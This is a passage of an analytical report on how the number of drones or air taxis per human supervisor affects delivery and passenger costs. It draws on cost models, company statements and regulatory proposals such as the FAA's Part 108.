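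Earlier research cited in the paper found that people supervising several vehicles perform worse when they are busy less than 40% or more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the workable range on this route is six to ten aircraft. Saephan and Sadler doubt that the 40–70% range applies directly to m:N operations. They also found that average busy time can be misleading. Among runs with the same number of aircraft, the least busy often had the longest queues because the calls came in clusters.

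Two simplifications skew the results in opposite directions. The formula assumes that call lengths vary much more than the researchers measured, and the standard correction for this cuts the average wait at twelve aircraft from 56 seconds to about 32. But the model also assumes that the supervisor switches between aircraft instantly, described in the paper as a best case. If switching added five seconds to every call, a supervisor with ten aircraft would be busy 92% of the time, and the most aircraft that one person could handle while staying below the 70% line would drop from ten to seven. With twelve, calls would arrive faster than the supervisor could answer them.

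The study covers one supervisor and points to the multi-server version of the model for teams. On its figures, two supervisors sharing 24 air taxis would cut the average wait from 56 seconds to about 25, but each would still be on the radio 80% of the time because pooling doesn't reduce the work.

These numbers don't apply to parcel drones, because Uncrewed Systems reports that current m:N flights take place mainly in special airspace around Dallas where routine contact with controllers isn't required. For air taxis on a route like this one, voice radio alone would limit one supervisor to about ten aircraft, even if the regulator permitted fifty.

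### What a company buys to reach a higher ratio

Before moving from 1:20 to 1:50, a company has to buy equipment and produce evidence that one person can manage 50 drones. Some of these costs grow with the fleet, while others are about the same for ten drones as for a thousand.

| Purchase | Purpose | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detect-and-avoid systems | Keep drones clear of other aircraft without a supervisor's help | Number of drones |
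| Data links | Carry commands and aircraft status, with a backup if one link fails | Number of drones and flight hours |
| Control room | Houses the desks, displays, and backup power and networks | Mostly fixed |
| Software assurance | Tests and documents that the software works and fails safely | Number of aircraft types and software updates |
| Training | Prepares supervisors for larger fleets and for emergencies | Number of supervisors and staff turnover |

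The cost of training, for example, can be converted to a cost per flight hour. Four weeks of training at $60 an hour costs $9,600 in wages. If the supervisor then works the rest of a 2,080-hour year and leaves, training adds $5 to each remaining paid hour, or about 62 cents per flight hour at an effective ratio of 8.

Regulation adds to the fixed costs. The FAA's proposed rule for routine BVLOS flights, Part 108, sets no universal ratio. It would bar anyone from being in charge of more aircraft than they can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions, according to *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025). FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case, so each company would have to justify a higher ratio itself.

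A package delivery permit, the simpler of two kinds of authorisation, would cover at most 100 aircraft, according to Nilsson's summary. A company with a larger fleet would need an operating certificate, which would bring a safety management system, a training programme that the FAA accepts, validation tests and closer oversight, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* explains that a small company could avoid building some of the software itself by hiring another firm to keep its flight paths clear of other drones'. These terms could still change. The final rule is due by 7 December 2026 and was still under federal review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

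A higher limit saves money only if a company flies enough hours to recover the fixed costs of reaching it. Suppose that moving from a limit of 20 drones per operator to a limit of 50 costs a company $1 million a year in control rooms, software assurance and regulatory work. If each operator still supervises half the limit on average, and the company still pays for 1.25 staff hours per desk hour, the effective ratio rises from 8 to 20 and supervision falls from $7.50 to $3 per flight hour. The company then needs about 222,000 flight hours a year to recover the $1 million. With quarter-hour flights, that is roughly 890,000 deliveries a year, more than the 800,000 that Wing had announced for its whole history by May 2026. A company making 130,000 deliveries a day, the number for which Zipline is seeking approval in Arizona, would reach that total in a week.

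Raising the limit from 50 to 100 is harder to justify because it saves only another $1.50 per flight hour. If this step also costs $1 million a year, the company needs about 2.7 million deliveries a year to cover that cost.

Volume matters just as much for the aircraft. Jenkins, in *An Introduction to The Economics of Flying Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, gives illustrative figures for long-range drones, which cost far more than the small ones that pilots fly within sight. The capital cost per flight hour falls from $71.43 to $20 as yearly use rises from 350 to 1,250 hours. If a pilot is paid $100 an hour, moving from 1:5 to 1:10 saves $10 per flight hour, while the increase in yearly use saves about $51. A company with too few customers to keep its drones in the air would therefore gain more from finding orders than from raising its ratio. More orders would also bring the number of drones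 each supervisor oversees closer to the limit.

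## Drone delivery: what the ratio does to the cost of a parcel

The usual estimate of how a higher ratio affects the cost of drone delivery comes from the consultancy McKinsey. In January 2023, McKinsey put the cost of one delivery at about $13.50 when each person handles one drone, and at $1.50 to $2 when each handles twenty. McKinsey's *Two if by land, one if by drone* describes the parcel as a six-inch cube travelling no more than five miles. The cost consists of labour, energy, the aircraft, maintenance and insurance.

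At $13.50, a drone delivery costs more than the same single delivery by car or van. McKinsey finds that at $1.50 to $2, it costs less per package than an electric car dropping off five packages on one trip, and about the same per package as a van dropping off a hundred.

### What McKinsey's 1:20 figure contains

Labour makes up as much as 95% of the $13.50, or about $12.83, which leaves 67 cents for everything else. If a ratio of 1:20 divided the whole labour bill by twenty, labour would fall to 64 cents and the total to about $1.32. McKinsey's figure is 18 to 68 cents higher, so its model must include more than 67 cents of costs that don't fall with the ratio.

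The two totals imply that those fixed costs are between $0.87 and $1.39 per delivery. They might include ground labour or the extra automation that a higher ratio needs. The labour share might also be lower than 95%, since McKinsey writes "up to". At 90%, the same calculation gives a total of $1.96. Either way, supervision accounts for only about 60 cents of the cost at 1:20, and moving to 1:100 would save about 50 cents.

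The $13.50 baseline also includes a visual observer, which most countries' rules then required. If the observer and the pilot earn the same and make up the whole labour bill, each costs $6.41 per delivery. Removing the observer would then cut the total to $7.09 with the ratio still at 1:1. That reduction is more than half of the saving between McKinsey's two figures. According to a footnote, the observer and the pilot may sometimes be the same person, in which case the change in ratio accounts for nearly all of the saving.

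Two people is the more natural reading for a five-mile trip, since someone has to watch the airspace the pilot can't see, and even two may be too few. Sacra's *BVLOS Enables Scalable Drone Delivery*, a digest of an interview with a Wing director, reports that Wing's approvals extended its range from one or two miles to as much as five. The director called flying without observers "crucial".

Wing and its main competitors have already achieved much of this saving. On McKinsey's figures, a company at 1:10 with no observers pays between $2.13 and $2.61 per delivery. Doubling its ratio to 1:20 would save about 60 cents, which is useful on a $4 delivery but far less than the $12 saving that the comparison with $13.50 implies.

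### An 88-cent forecast from 2015

The ratio was also decisive in an estimate that predates McKinsey's. In *How Can Amazon Charge $1 for Drone Delivery?*, written for the investment firm ARK Invest, Keeney (2015) estimated that Amazon could deliver parcels by drone for 88 cents each. Keeney assumed 400 million parcels a year, 30,000 to 40,000 drones making 30 deliveries a day each, and one person for every ten to twelve drones. About 6,000 people at $50,000 a year would account for $300 million of the almost $350 million in total running costs.

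Supervision therefore cost 75 cents a parcel, and electricity, maintenance and mobile data together cost about 12 cents. The forecast includes no labor for loading parcels or changing batteries, although its budget includes 50,000 spare batteries for swapping between flights. Keeney warned that costs could exceed $1 if each person handled half as many drones, but her figures imply about $1.60. *The Economics of Drone Delivery* (Wang, 2015) mentions rival estimates of $10 to $17 that assumed more pilots.

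The ratio turned out to be the most realistic part of the forecast. Other delivery companies now operate ten or more drones per supervisor. Keeney was badly wrong about the price of Amazon's aircraft and how long Amazon would take to build up volume. She assumed a drone would cost $1,000 to $3,000, but Wikipedia's *Amazon Prime Air* gives $146,000 for the model Amazon was flying in 2022. At that price, a fleet of 35,000 would cost about $5 billion, compared with the $80 million she allowed for drones and batteries.

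The same article puts Amazon's cost at $484 or more per delivery in 2022, with an expected fall to $63 by 2025. Supervision can explain only part of the $484, which would pay a $60-an-hour supervisor for a full working day. Amazon delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone between January and mid-August 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon isn’t giving up on Jeff Bezos’ drone deliveries dream*), about a thousandth of Keeney's annual volume. The company still aims to deliver 500 million packages a year in 2029 (Molla, *Amazon drone delivery costs customers $9.99 but Amazon a lot more*), which is on Keeney's scale.

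### Seoul, with supervisors added

ARK's forecast left out ground labour. The Seoul model by Nam and colleagues leaves out flight supervision instead. Its network carries 47,674 parcels a month, about 1% of the deliveries one logistics company made in the city in June 2022. In the model, a parcel costs $1.18 to deliver with one hub and $2.20 with four.

With one hub, the $1.18 per delivery consists of roughly 50 cents for ground labour, 37 cents for replacement batteries, 17 cents for rent and other hub expenses, 10 cents for motors and 4 cents for electricity. Hub costs, including ground labour, make up 57% of the total with one hub and 77% with four. Adding hubs allows for lighter drones that use less energy, but it raises the number of staff on duty from five to thirteen and the cost of ground labour from 50 cents to about $1.30 per delivery. This increase in labour cost accounts for most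 of the difference between the cheapest network and the most expensive.

The table repeats the earlier calculation at other ratios for the one-hub network, which has about 19 drones in the air. The Korean columns use the model's rate of $8.85 an hour. The US columns use $60 an hour for supervisors and an assumed $25 for ground staff, and leave all other costs unchanged. Neither version includes staff to cover breaks.

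| Ratio | Supervision per delivery, Korean pay | Total cost, Korean pay | Supervision per delivery, US pay | Total cost, US pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $1.94 | $3.12 | $13.18 | $15.28 |
| 1:5 | $0.40 | $1.58 | $2.72 | $4.82 |
| 1:20 | $0.10 | $1.28 | $0.68 | $2.78 |
| 1:50 | $0.10 | $1.28 | $0.68 | $2.78 |

The US total at 1:1 is close to McKinsey's $13.50. The two models also nearly agree on costs other than labour, at 68 cents in Seoul and 67 cents in McKinsey's baseline. This is partly coincidence, because McKinsey includes the aircraft and insurance but not rent, while Nam and colleagues include rent but not the aircraft or insurance. Still, almost all of the gap between a $13.50 parcel and a $1.18 parcel comes from wages and from whether anyone is paid to supervise.

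Raising the ratio beyond 1:20 saves nothing more, because a single supervisor already covers the whole network. At that ratio, ground labour costs more per parcel than supervision, at 50 cents against 10 cents on Korean pay and $1.42 against 68 cents on US pay. Halving the model's four minutes of ground work per flight would save 20 cents a parcel on Korean pay, twice as much as removing the last supervisor.

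Several of the model's assumptions make delivery look cheaper than it would be. In the model, 20 drones are enough to keep 19 in the air, because it allows no time for loading them on the ground. It leaves out depreciation, insurance and traffic management fees, and Nam and colleagues say real operating costs are likely to be higher. It also has each flight make about 1.7 deliveries on average, since a drone can make more than one before returning. If every flight carried a single parcel, the hub would need seven people rather than five, and ground labour would rise to about 70 cents.

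Including the aircraft may add little to the cost of a delivery, depending on their price. The 20 drones in the model cost about $50,000, so even if they lasted only a year they would add 9 cents to each delivery. Twenty of Amazon's 2022 drones would add about $5.10 under the same assumptions. Nam and colleagues cite two other estimates, one of €0.40 to €2.51 per meal order and one of €4.17 per parcel. The second includes vehicles, batteries, labour and infrastructure over five years.

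### What companies report

Delivery companies rarely publish their full costs, and the fee a customer pays is a poor measure of them. The fullest account comes from Bobby Healy, chief executive of the Irish company Manna, who gave Fortune (2020) a forecast and discussed costs again four years later in a podcast interview, The Vertical Space's *#70 Bobby Healy, Manna*. DroneXL's *Drone Delivery in 2026* lists Zipline's fees in Texas. EMARKETER's *FAQ on drone delivery* gives figures for the delivery company DroneUp that are probably older than the page itself.

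| Company | Date | Amount per delivery | What the amount is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manna | 2020 | About $1 | Forecast of full cost | Fortune |
| Manna | 2024 | Just under $4 | Full cost, with depreciation | The Vertical Space |
| Amazon | 2022 | $63 | Internal projection for 2025 | EMARKETER |
| Amazon | August 2026 | $0 to $4.99 | Customer fee | Herrera |
| Zipline | August 2026 | $0.99 plus 20% of the order, up to $6 | Customer fee | DroneXL |
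| Zipline | August 2026 | About $1 | Chief executive's claim for a flight at scale | DroneXL |
| DroneUp | Undated | About $30, with a goal below $7 | Charge per delivery | EMARKETER |

Amazon's fees for drone delivery may reveal little about its costs. Prime members once paid $9.99 for a drone delivery, when Molla described the programme as "deeply unprofitable". They now pay $2.99, or nothing if they spend $50 or more, and other customers pay $4.99. Costs may have fallen too, but Amazon could charge these fees even if they hadn't, because, as Herrera notes, it subsidises its whole delivery system with seller fees and Prime subscriptions.

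The comparison with ground delivery is also imprecise. EMARKETER's *Amazon says its drone deliveries will launch later this year* compares the $63 projection with the $4.50 to $5.50 per package that Amazon was estimated to pay its delivery partners, while the later FAQ gives $6 to $10 for ground delivery in general. Molla treats the $63 as Amazon's expected loss on each package and EMARKETER treats it as the cost, but the difference is small because customers pay only a few dollars.

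Healy's numbers are more useful because he breaks them down. In 2024 he said Manna's cost per delivery had fallen from $20 or $30 two years earlier to just under $4, and he could see a clear path to $2. His total includes packaging, maintenance, staff and depreciation. He named the person who loads the drone as the largest cost, followed by the battery.

One loader handles 20 to 30 flights an hour, so each delivery takes two to three minutes of a loader's time. Healy told the Irish Examiner in early 2026 (*Drone deliveries in Cork*) that one person supervises ten aircraft making up to 80 deliveries an hour, which at that peak is 45 seconds of supervision per delivery. He concluded that "the labour costs are very low", but he counted only the supervisor. Eighty deliveries an hour would also keep about three or four loaders busy.

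If a supervisor earns $60 an hour and a loader earns $25, which are assumed wages rather than Manna's, each delivery costs 75 cents for 45 seconds of supervision and 83 cents to $1.25 for loading. Doubling Manna's ratio to 1:20 would save about 38 cents per delivery, while raising a loader's pace from 20 flights an hour to 30 would save 42 cents. Supervision would cost more than loading only if supervisors earned about three or four times as much as loaders.

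Healy also says that Manna makes money on every delivery but is not profitable as a company. It had 175 people in early 2026. If 100 of them worked in engineering, sales and other jobs not counted in the cost of a delivery, and each cost $80,000 a year, Manna would need 8 million deliveries a year at a margin of $1 each to pay for them. It had made just over 300,000 deliveries in Ireland when it stopped flying there in June, according to sUAS News' *Manna Air Delivery Announces Strategic Pause of Delivery Operations* (2026).

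### Supervision, loading or too few orders

Wing's Dallas operation is large enough to test which of these costs matters most. In 2025 its chief executive, Adam Woodworth, said in The Vertical Space's *#102 Adam Woodworth, Wing* that the company had made more than 100,000 deliveries from about 20 sites there in the previous quarter. That is roughly 1,100 deliveries a day, or 55 per site. He thought one supervisor could cover 36 aircraft at the time.

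If a delivery takes ten minutes of flying and the sites are open twelve hours a day, those 1,100 deliveries keep an average of 15 drones in the air across Dallas. One supervisor could cover that with capacity to spare. Woodworth also mentioned weekend days with almost 2,000 deliveries, which would average about 28 drones in the air and require a second supervisor at mealtimes. At 1:1, an average day's traffic would need 15 supervisors and cost about $12 per delivery. With two supervisors on duty all day, the cost is $1.64, and with one it is 82 cents. These figures assume $60 an hour per supervisor and include cover for breaks.

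So the ratio was once the main obstacle, and it still is for a company that flies with an observer or at close to 1:1. In this example, a company that has reached Wing's ratio can save at most another $1.64. It could save half of that without a higher limit, either by finding enough work for two supervisors or by managing with one.

Loading looks far more expensive at the same sites. Stationing one worker at each site for twelve hours at $25 an hour costs $300 a day, or $5.45 for each of 55 deliveries. But at Manna's pace, loading 55 orders takes only two or three hours. The worker is idle for the other nine or ten hours because there are too few orders, and that idle time accounts for more than $4 of the $5.45.

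Companies can avoid paying for those hours by having shop staff load drones between other tasks. Sacra's *Drone Delivery Needs Airline Efficiency* reports that people pick and pack the orders at Wing's early sites and often load them too, and that Wing's next step is an automatic loader. If a Walmart employee loads the drone, Wing's cost per delivery falls, but Walmart still pays for two or three minutes of work. An estimate of drone delivery costs that leaves out shop staff will tend to overstate supervision's share of the total.

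One of Manna's Dublin sites made about 45,000 deliveries in 18 months and peaked at more than 50 an hour, according to Sacra's *Manna Micro Hub Profitability Model*. That averages about 82 a day, which the site could have delivered in less than two hours at its peak rate. At the wages used above, a supervisor and a loader working only at that site for twelve hours a day would have cost over $12 per delivery. Healy's figure of just under $4 therefore depends on busier days, shorter shifts or staff shared among sites. He told The Vertical Space that weekends became profitable before weekdays did, and that Manna cares much more about keeping its people busy than about keeping its aircraft busy.

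Idle aircraft cost money too, although less than idle people. Healy expects a Manna drone to last 75,000 deliveries, which keeps depreciation per flight low. At 80 deliveries a day, the drone would reach that total in about two and a half years. At five a day it would take 41 years, and the company would have replaced it long before then. Nakamura (2026), in *DoorDash Just Got FAA Clearance to Fly Its Own Drones*, argues that the economics depend entirely on deliveries per drone per day, and puts the current average at five and the break-even point against human couriers at 27. The argument rests on a rough cost curve that puts the cost per delivery at $22 when a drone makes five a day. A $10,000 drone, the price Nakamura assumes, would account for less than $2 of that if it lasted three years. The rest would have to come from people, sites and other fixed costs, which are also spread over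 too few deliveries when demand is low.

Nam and colleagues vary demand directly while keeping one hub in Seoul. Their cost per delivery falls from $1.71 to $1.00 as monthly volume rises about twentyfold. The table adds the cost of supervisors at Korean pay and assumes that flying time and the number of flights grow in proportion to deliveries.

| Deliveries per month | Cost without supervision | Ground labour within that cost | Supervision at 1:20 | At 1:50 | At 1:100 |
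|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,683 | $1.71 | $0.82 | $0.41 | $0.41 | $0.41 |
| 47,674 | $1.18 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 239,637 | $1.00 | $0.38 | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.02 |

At the lowest volume, fewer than five drones are in the air on average, so a higher limit on drones per operator saves nothing. Growing to the middle volume saves 84 cents a delivery with no change in the ratio. A limit above 1:20 saves money only at the highest volume, where raising it from 1:20 to 1:100 saves 8 cents a delivery. Ground labour still costs 38 cents a delivery at that volume.

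The companies' plans suggest they also see volume as the problem. Companies using drones "are working to amass enough consumer demand" to bring the cost per delivery below that of bikes or cars, according to RBC Wealth Management's *DoorDash Takes to the Sky With Its Own Drones*. Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to reach nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of the year, and that Uber and Zipline are aiming for a million Uber Eats deliveries a day by the end of 2029. Regulation can also limit volume. Manna blamed its exit from Ireland on planning rules and the lack of a national framework. In July it opened in Tulsa, Oklahoma, where it expects to create more than 1,000 jobs in three years in flight operations, maintenance, manufacturing and customer support, according to sUAS News' *Manna Air Delivery Launches U.S. Operations in Tulsa* (2026).

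Getting more orders at each store lowers the loading cost per delivery, but opening more stores doesn't. Wing expects to operate from more than 270 Walmart stores by 2027. If each made 55 deliveries a day, as in Dallas, the network would have about 206 drones in the air on average. It would need six supervisors at 1:36 and three at 1:100, so the higher limit would save about 18 cents per delivery. A loader stationed at each store would still cost $5.45 per delivery, because new stores don't add deliveries at existing ones. If orders per store doubled instead, the loader cost would fall by $2.73 per delivery.

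## Air taxis and regional cargo aircraft: what the ratio does to costs

A delivery drone has no room for a pilot, so a higher ratio can save only supervisors' pay. Air taxis and small cargo aeroplanes start with a pilot on board, and moving the pilot to the ground can save money even at 1:1. An air taxi company can sell the pilot's seat to a passenger, and a cargo company no longer has to pay a pilot to wait beside a parked aircraft. Neither saving depends on the operator ratio, although it is easy to credit both to it.

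### Pilot pay on trips to Los Angeles airport

*Like Uber or Like Buses?* (Cao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) models an air taxi network linking Los Angeles International Airport with eight sites around the region. The aircraft seat four passengers each and compete with ride-hailing cars on time and price. In the main case, 30 aircraft make 936 passenger flights a day and 106 empty flights to reach their next passengers.

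The model gives costs per available seat mile, meaning one passenger seat flown one mile, whether or not anyone buys it.

| Operating cost | Cents per available seat mile | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiports | 37.0 | 29% |
| Pilots | 34.0 | 27% |
| Maintenance | 19.0 | 15% |
| Battery replacement | 13.0 | 10% |
| Overheads | 11.5 | 9% |
| Energy | 7.8 | 6% |
| Insurance | 5.6 | 4% |
| Total | 127.9 | 100% |

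Vertiports, the sites where air taxis land and charge, cost slightly more than pilots here. Each vertiport costs a fixed $1 million a year to run, so a larger fleet spreads that cost over more flights. Pilot hours, however, increase with the amount of flying. With 50 aircraft, the fleet size that gives the best return on investment, pilots become the largest operating cost.

The pilot figure comes from an hourly rate of $61, the cost of a commercial helicopter pilot. With W as that rate:

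pilot cost per available seat mile = W / (passenger seats × average speed)

The fleet covers 16,648 miles in 371 aircraft hours a day, an average of 45 miles an hour. With four seats and a pilot cost of $61 an hour, the pilot costs $61 / (4 × 45), or about 34 cents, per seat-mile.

Suppose the company replaces its pilots with supervisors on the ground, also at $61 an hour, and no other cost changes. At 1:3, labour falls from 34.0 cents to 11.3 and total operating cost falls by 18%. At 1:10, the total falls by 24%. No ratio can save more than 27%, because that is the pilots' share of total operating cost.

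The $4 parcel delivery described earlier was far more sensitive to the ratio, because supervision made up 83% of its cost at 1:1.

Even 27% overstates the maximum saving as a share of full costs, because the table leaves out the cost of buying the aircraft and building the vertiports. Cao and colleagues estimate that cost at $89.4 million, including land. Spreading it evenly over the 15 years they use to calculate returns, and ignoring interest, adds about 25 cents per seat mile. The most any ratio could save then falls to 22%, and a 1:3 ratio saves 15%.

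For the whole fleet, a 1:3 ratio saves about $5.5 million a year, or $184,000 per aircraft. Moving to 1:10 saves another $1.9 million. Out of these savings, the company has to pay for a control room and data links, and the manufacturer has to recover the cost of certifying an aircraft without a pilot. If certification added $500 million to development costs, the manufacturer would need about 270 aircraft in service for ten years to recover it, even if customers handed over the whole saving from 1:3. Insurance premiums could also rise. If they doubled for pilotless aircraft, the extra 5.6 cents would cancel a quarter of the saving from 1:3. None of these figures includes accident costs.

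Idle time could raise or lower the savings. The model includes pilot pay only for aircraft hours. If the company had to pay pilots for 1.5 hours per aircraft hour, they would cost 51 cents per seat mile and make up 35% of the total, so there would be more to save. Supervisors have idle time too, so the wage bill depends on the effective ratio. If a supervisor with a limit of three aircraft averaged two in flight, operating cost would fall by 13% rather than 18%.

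Pricing affects profit more than supervision does in this model. When the company varies its fares with demand instead of charging a flat $3 a mile, daily profit rises from about $52,000 to $123,000. Free supervision would add less than $23,000 a day to that $123,000. Variable fares also shift the fleet towards longer trips, on which aircraft spend more of their time at cruising speed. This raises average speed from 36 to 45 miles an hour and cuts pilot cost per seat mile by 20%, with a pilot still in every aircraft.

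### Selling the pilot's seat

If an aircraft with four passenger seats gains a fifth and costs the same to fly, its cost per passenger seat falls by a fifth. In general, adding one seat to an aircraft with n passenger seats cuts the cost per seat by a fraction of 1/(n + 1), which is half for an aircraft that had one passenger seat and a seventh for one that had six.

The table applies this to the Los Angeles figures. The left two columns show the saving from sharing supervisors alone, and the right two also include the fifth seat.

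| Ratio | Cost per seat mile, four seats | Cut | Cost per seat mile, five seats | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | $1.28 | 0% | $1.02 | 20% |
| 1:3 | $1.05 | 18% | $0.84 | 34% |
| 1:5 | $1.01 | 21% | $0.81 | 37% |
| 1:10 | $0.97 | 24% | $0.78 | 39% |
| 1:20 | $0.96 | 25% | $0.76 | 40% |

Adding a fifth seat while keeping one supervisor per aircraft saves more than having one supervisor oversee three aircraft without the extra seat. A forecast that compares a piloted four-seat aircraft with a pilotless five-seat one at a ratio of 1:10 would show a 39% cut in costs, but only about half of that would come from sharing supervisors.

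This saving is at most a fifth. The new passenger weighs about as much as the pilot did, so energy use should barely change, but some other costs may grow with the number of seats. Maintenance, for example, is 19 cents per seat mile in the model. If it does rise with each seat, the saving is 17%.

The company also has to sell the seat. In the Los Angeles model, the average passenger flight fills three of its four seats. A fifth seat earns money only on flights that would otherwise leave someone behind. On other flights, it lowers the cost per seat mile but not the cost per passenger. The seat would sell more often under the flat $3 fare, when the average flight carries 3.6 people, but the service is less profitable at that fare.

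Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Aircraft and Fleet Sizing for Regional Air Mobility* that extra seats do not always pay for themselves. The study, which has a co-author from the air taxi developer Wisk, compared aircraft with four, six and eight seats on routes between three US college towns and nearby cities. Six seats generally worked best where demand was dense or evenly balanced. Four worked best between the University of Florida and Orlando, where about twice as many people travel one way as the other. Larger aircraft cost more to fly in the model, but removing the pilot frees a seat without requiring a larger aircraft, so that seat needs fewer extra passengers to pay for itself.

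### Promised fares and modelled fares

Uber's 2016 plan for air taxis gave prices of $3.60 to $10.90 per passenger mile with half the seats filled. Cao and colleagues, who cite the plan, saw no indication that the service would be viable in the long term at those prices. Janning and colleagues examined Uber's cost targets, in which pilots account for 36% of direct operating cost. Using one pilot for every three aircraft would cut direct operating cost by 24% on those targets, compared with 18% in Los Angeles.

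Manufacturers later promised fares at or below the bottom of Uber's range. *Advanced Air Mobility on the runway to commercialization*, a 2024 study by Roland Berger and the German Aerospace Center, lists $3.00 per passenger mile for Joby and $3.30 for Archer, both for a mature market. The study also models three services from Hamburg, with fares that include the cost of the aircraft, 25% for overheads and a 13% profit margin.

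| Service | Distance | Passengers per flight | Modelled fare per passenger mile | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City taxi | 7.5 miles | 1 | $25.60 to $52.00 | $193 to $392 |
| Airport shuttle | 10.7 miles | 3 | $7.70 to $16.40 | $82 to $175 |
| Inter-city | 140 miles | 4.5 | $1.60 to $2.30 | $219 to $327 |

The airport shuttle is closest to the service Joby and Archer plan, and its lowest fare is more than twice what either company promised. Roland Berger finds that costs start above manufacturers' claims, although it also concludes that its analysis "showed no major deviations". The short route explains part of the gap. For airport trips of 20 to 40 miles, Roland Berger expects fares of $4 to $10 per passenger mile, and the low end of that range is close to the manufacturers' figures.

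A remote pilot would cut the city taxi's fare in half, to between $13 and $26, according to the study. The aircraft has one passenger seat and one pilot's seat, so moving the pilot to the ground lets two passengers share the cost of the flight. The fare would halve even if each pilot supervised only one aircraft, as long as the extra seat was sold on every flight. If the company sold it on half of them, the fare would fall by a third.

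The ratio may affect only a small part of the airport shuttle's fare. At the Los Angeles rate of $61 an hour, a pilot costs $12.20 for the 12-minute flight. With the study's overheads and profit margin, that is about 54 cents per passenger mile, or 7% of the lowest fare. Raising the landing fee by $25 adds $1.10 per passenger mile, and moving from the study's favourable battery assumptions to its unfavourable ones adds $5.30.

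The shuttle's 20 daily flights take only four hours in the air. If the company pays a pilot for ten hours to cover them, the labour cost rises from 54 cents to $1.34 per passenger mile. The extra 80 cents pays for time on the ground. A remote pilot could save much of that expense, even at a ratio of 1:1, by switching to another aircraft during that time.

Even removing the pilot altogether wouldn't bring fares on this route down to the promised level. Eliminating the 54 cents of pilot cost and adding a fifth seat that sells as often as the other four would cut the lowest fare from $7.70 to about $5.70, still nearly twice Joby's $3.00. The rest of the reduction would have to come from cheaper landings, longer-lasting batteries and longer routes.

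### The ratios that air taxi developers plan

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, plans to start at 1:3, with one "multivehicle supervisor" managing three air taxis by 2030, according to Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Unveils Proposed Concept Of Operations*. A Wisk representative told NBAA, the US business aviation association, that a supervisor might have "up to three aircraft". Aviation Week's *Wisk Aero Exec Describes Autonomy First Approach* reports that the company expects to raise the number per supervisor to five, eight and eventually ten or more as operations mature.

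Based on the Los Angeles figures, Wisk's starting ratio of three aircraft per supervisor cuts operating costs by 18% if supervisors always have three aircraft in flight. The saving rises to 21% with five aircraft, 23% with eight and 24% with ten, so going from three to ten adds only six percentage points.

*Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous Flight* (Weitering, 2026) reports that Wisk considers a ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft essential. The design of its aircraft suggests one reason. The Gen 6 has four passenger seats and no space for a pilot, according to Aerospace America, while Joby's aircraft carries four passengers and a pilot, according to ASSURE's *From Manned Cargo to UAS Cargo Operations* (2023). At 1:1, Wisk would pay as many people per aircraft as Joby and have the same number of seats to sell, but it would also have to pay for the control room and data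 links. A smaller cabin may save some weight and energy, but Wisk gains an advantage on labour only if each supervisor handles more than one aircraft.

In July 2026, Wisk and NASA announced that they had simulated the 1:3 ratio on routes around the San Francisco Bay Area. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists operating costs and a shortage of pilots among the reasons for the research. A company that can't hire enough pilots has to leave some aircraft on the ground, so a shortage gives it a reason to raise the ratio even if that saves little in wages.

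Wisk executive Lovegren told Aviation Week that technology, procedures and regulation all limit the ratio at first, so the company doesn't expect better software alone to raise it. One limit is the radio call to air traffic control before each take-off. Wisk hopes to reduce or eliminate these calls with the FAA's help. That would matter on busy routes, because in Saephan and Sadler's simulation, radio calls alone would have limited a supervisor to about ten air taxis, the most Wisk plans to assign to one person.

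Because Joby and Archer are starting with pilots on board, their first services have to cover a pilot's full wage on each flight. NBAA says developers commonly treat piloted aircraft as an interim step towards full autonomy. Joby is working towards that autonomy by testing its automated Caravan.

These companies could save more later by starting with a pilot on board. If Joby could convert its aircraft to carry a fifth passenger in the pilot's seat, it could cut its cost per seat by up to 20%, even with one remote pilot per aircraft. That is slightly more than Wisk would save by going from 1:1 to 1:3 on the Los Angeles figures. But Joby would need approval for the change, and would first have to run a service that was viable without the saving.

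### Cargo pilots who spend the day waiting

An air taxi in the Los Angeles model runs for about 12 hours a day. The small turboprops in the FAA's cost tables fly about 333 hours a year, which the air taxi would reach in four weeks. Regional cargo aircraft are often small turboprops, such as the Cessna Caravan, which has one pilot and typically carries a ton or more of freight between a hub and a small town. Larger types need two pilots.

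*Automated Air Cargo Operations Market Research and Forecast* (Andrews, Lara and colleagues, 2021), a study for NASA, explains why the pilots of regional cargo aircraft fly so little. Flights are short, and many aircraft wait a long time at the far end for their return flight to the hub, so the crew has to wait too. A remote pilot can land one aircraft and then fly another somewhere else.

Suppose a pilot earning $60 an hour flies one hour out in the morning and one hour back in the evening, and the company pays for a ten-hour day. The pilot costs $600 for two flight hours, or $300 per flight hour, which is close to the FAA's figure of $312 for this class of aircraft. The table compares that cost with the cost of a person on the ground working the same hours at the same pay.

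| Arrangement | Flight hours per paid day | Labour cost per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot on board, flying for two hours | 2 | $300 |
| Remote pilot at 1:1, busy for six hours | 6 | $100 |
| Supervisor at 1:3, busy for two hours | 6 | $100 |
| Supervisor at 1:3, busy for six hours | 18 | $33 |
| Supervisor at 1:10, busy for six hours | 60 | $10 |

Labour falls from $300 to $100 per flight hour if a remote pilot flies one aircraft after another for six hours, or if a supervisor handles three at once for two hours. Once the company has filled the remote pilot's day, going to 1:3 saves another $67 per flight hour, and going from 1:3 to 1:10 saves a further $23. The largest saving, $200, therefore doesn't require anyone to divide their attention between aircraft.

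Andrews and colleagues forecast a similar pattern for staffing, with the average number of pilots per regional aircraft falling from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to 0.2, depending on the level of automation. More than three-quarters of that reduction comes from the first step. They don't specify which level of automation gives which figure, but a fleet flown remotely at 1:1 could reach 0.5 if no more than half its aircraft were in the air at once.

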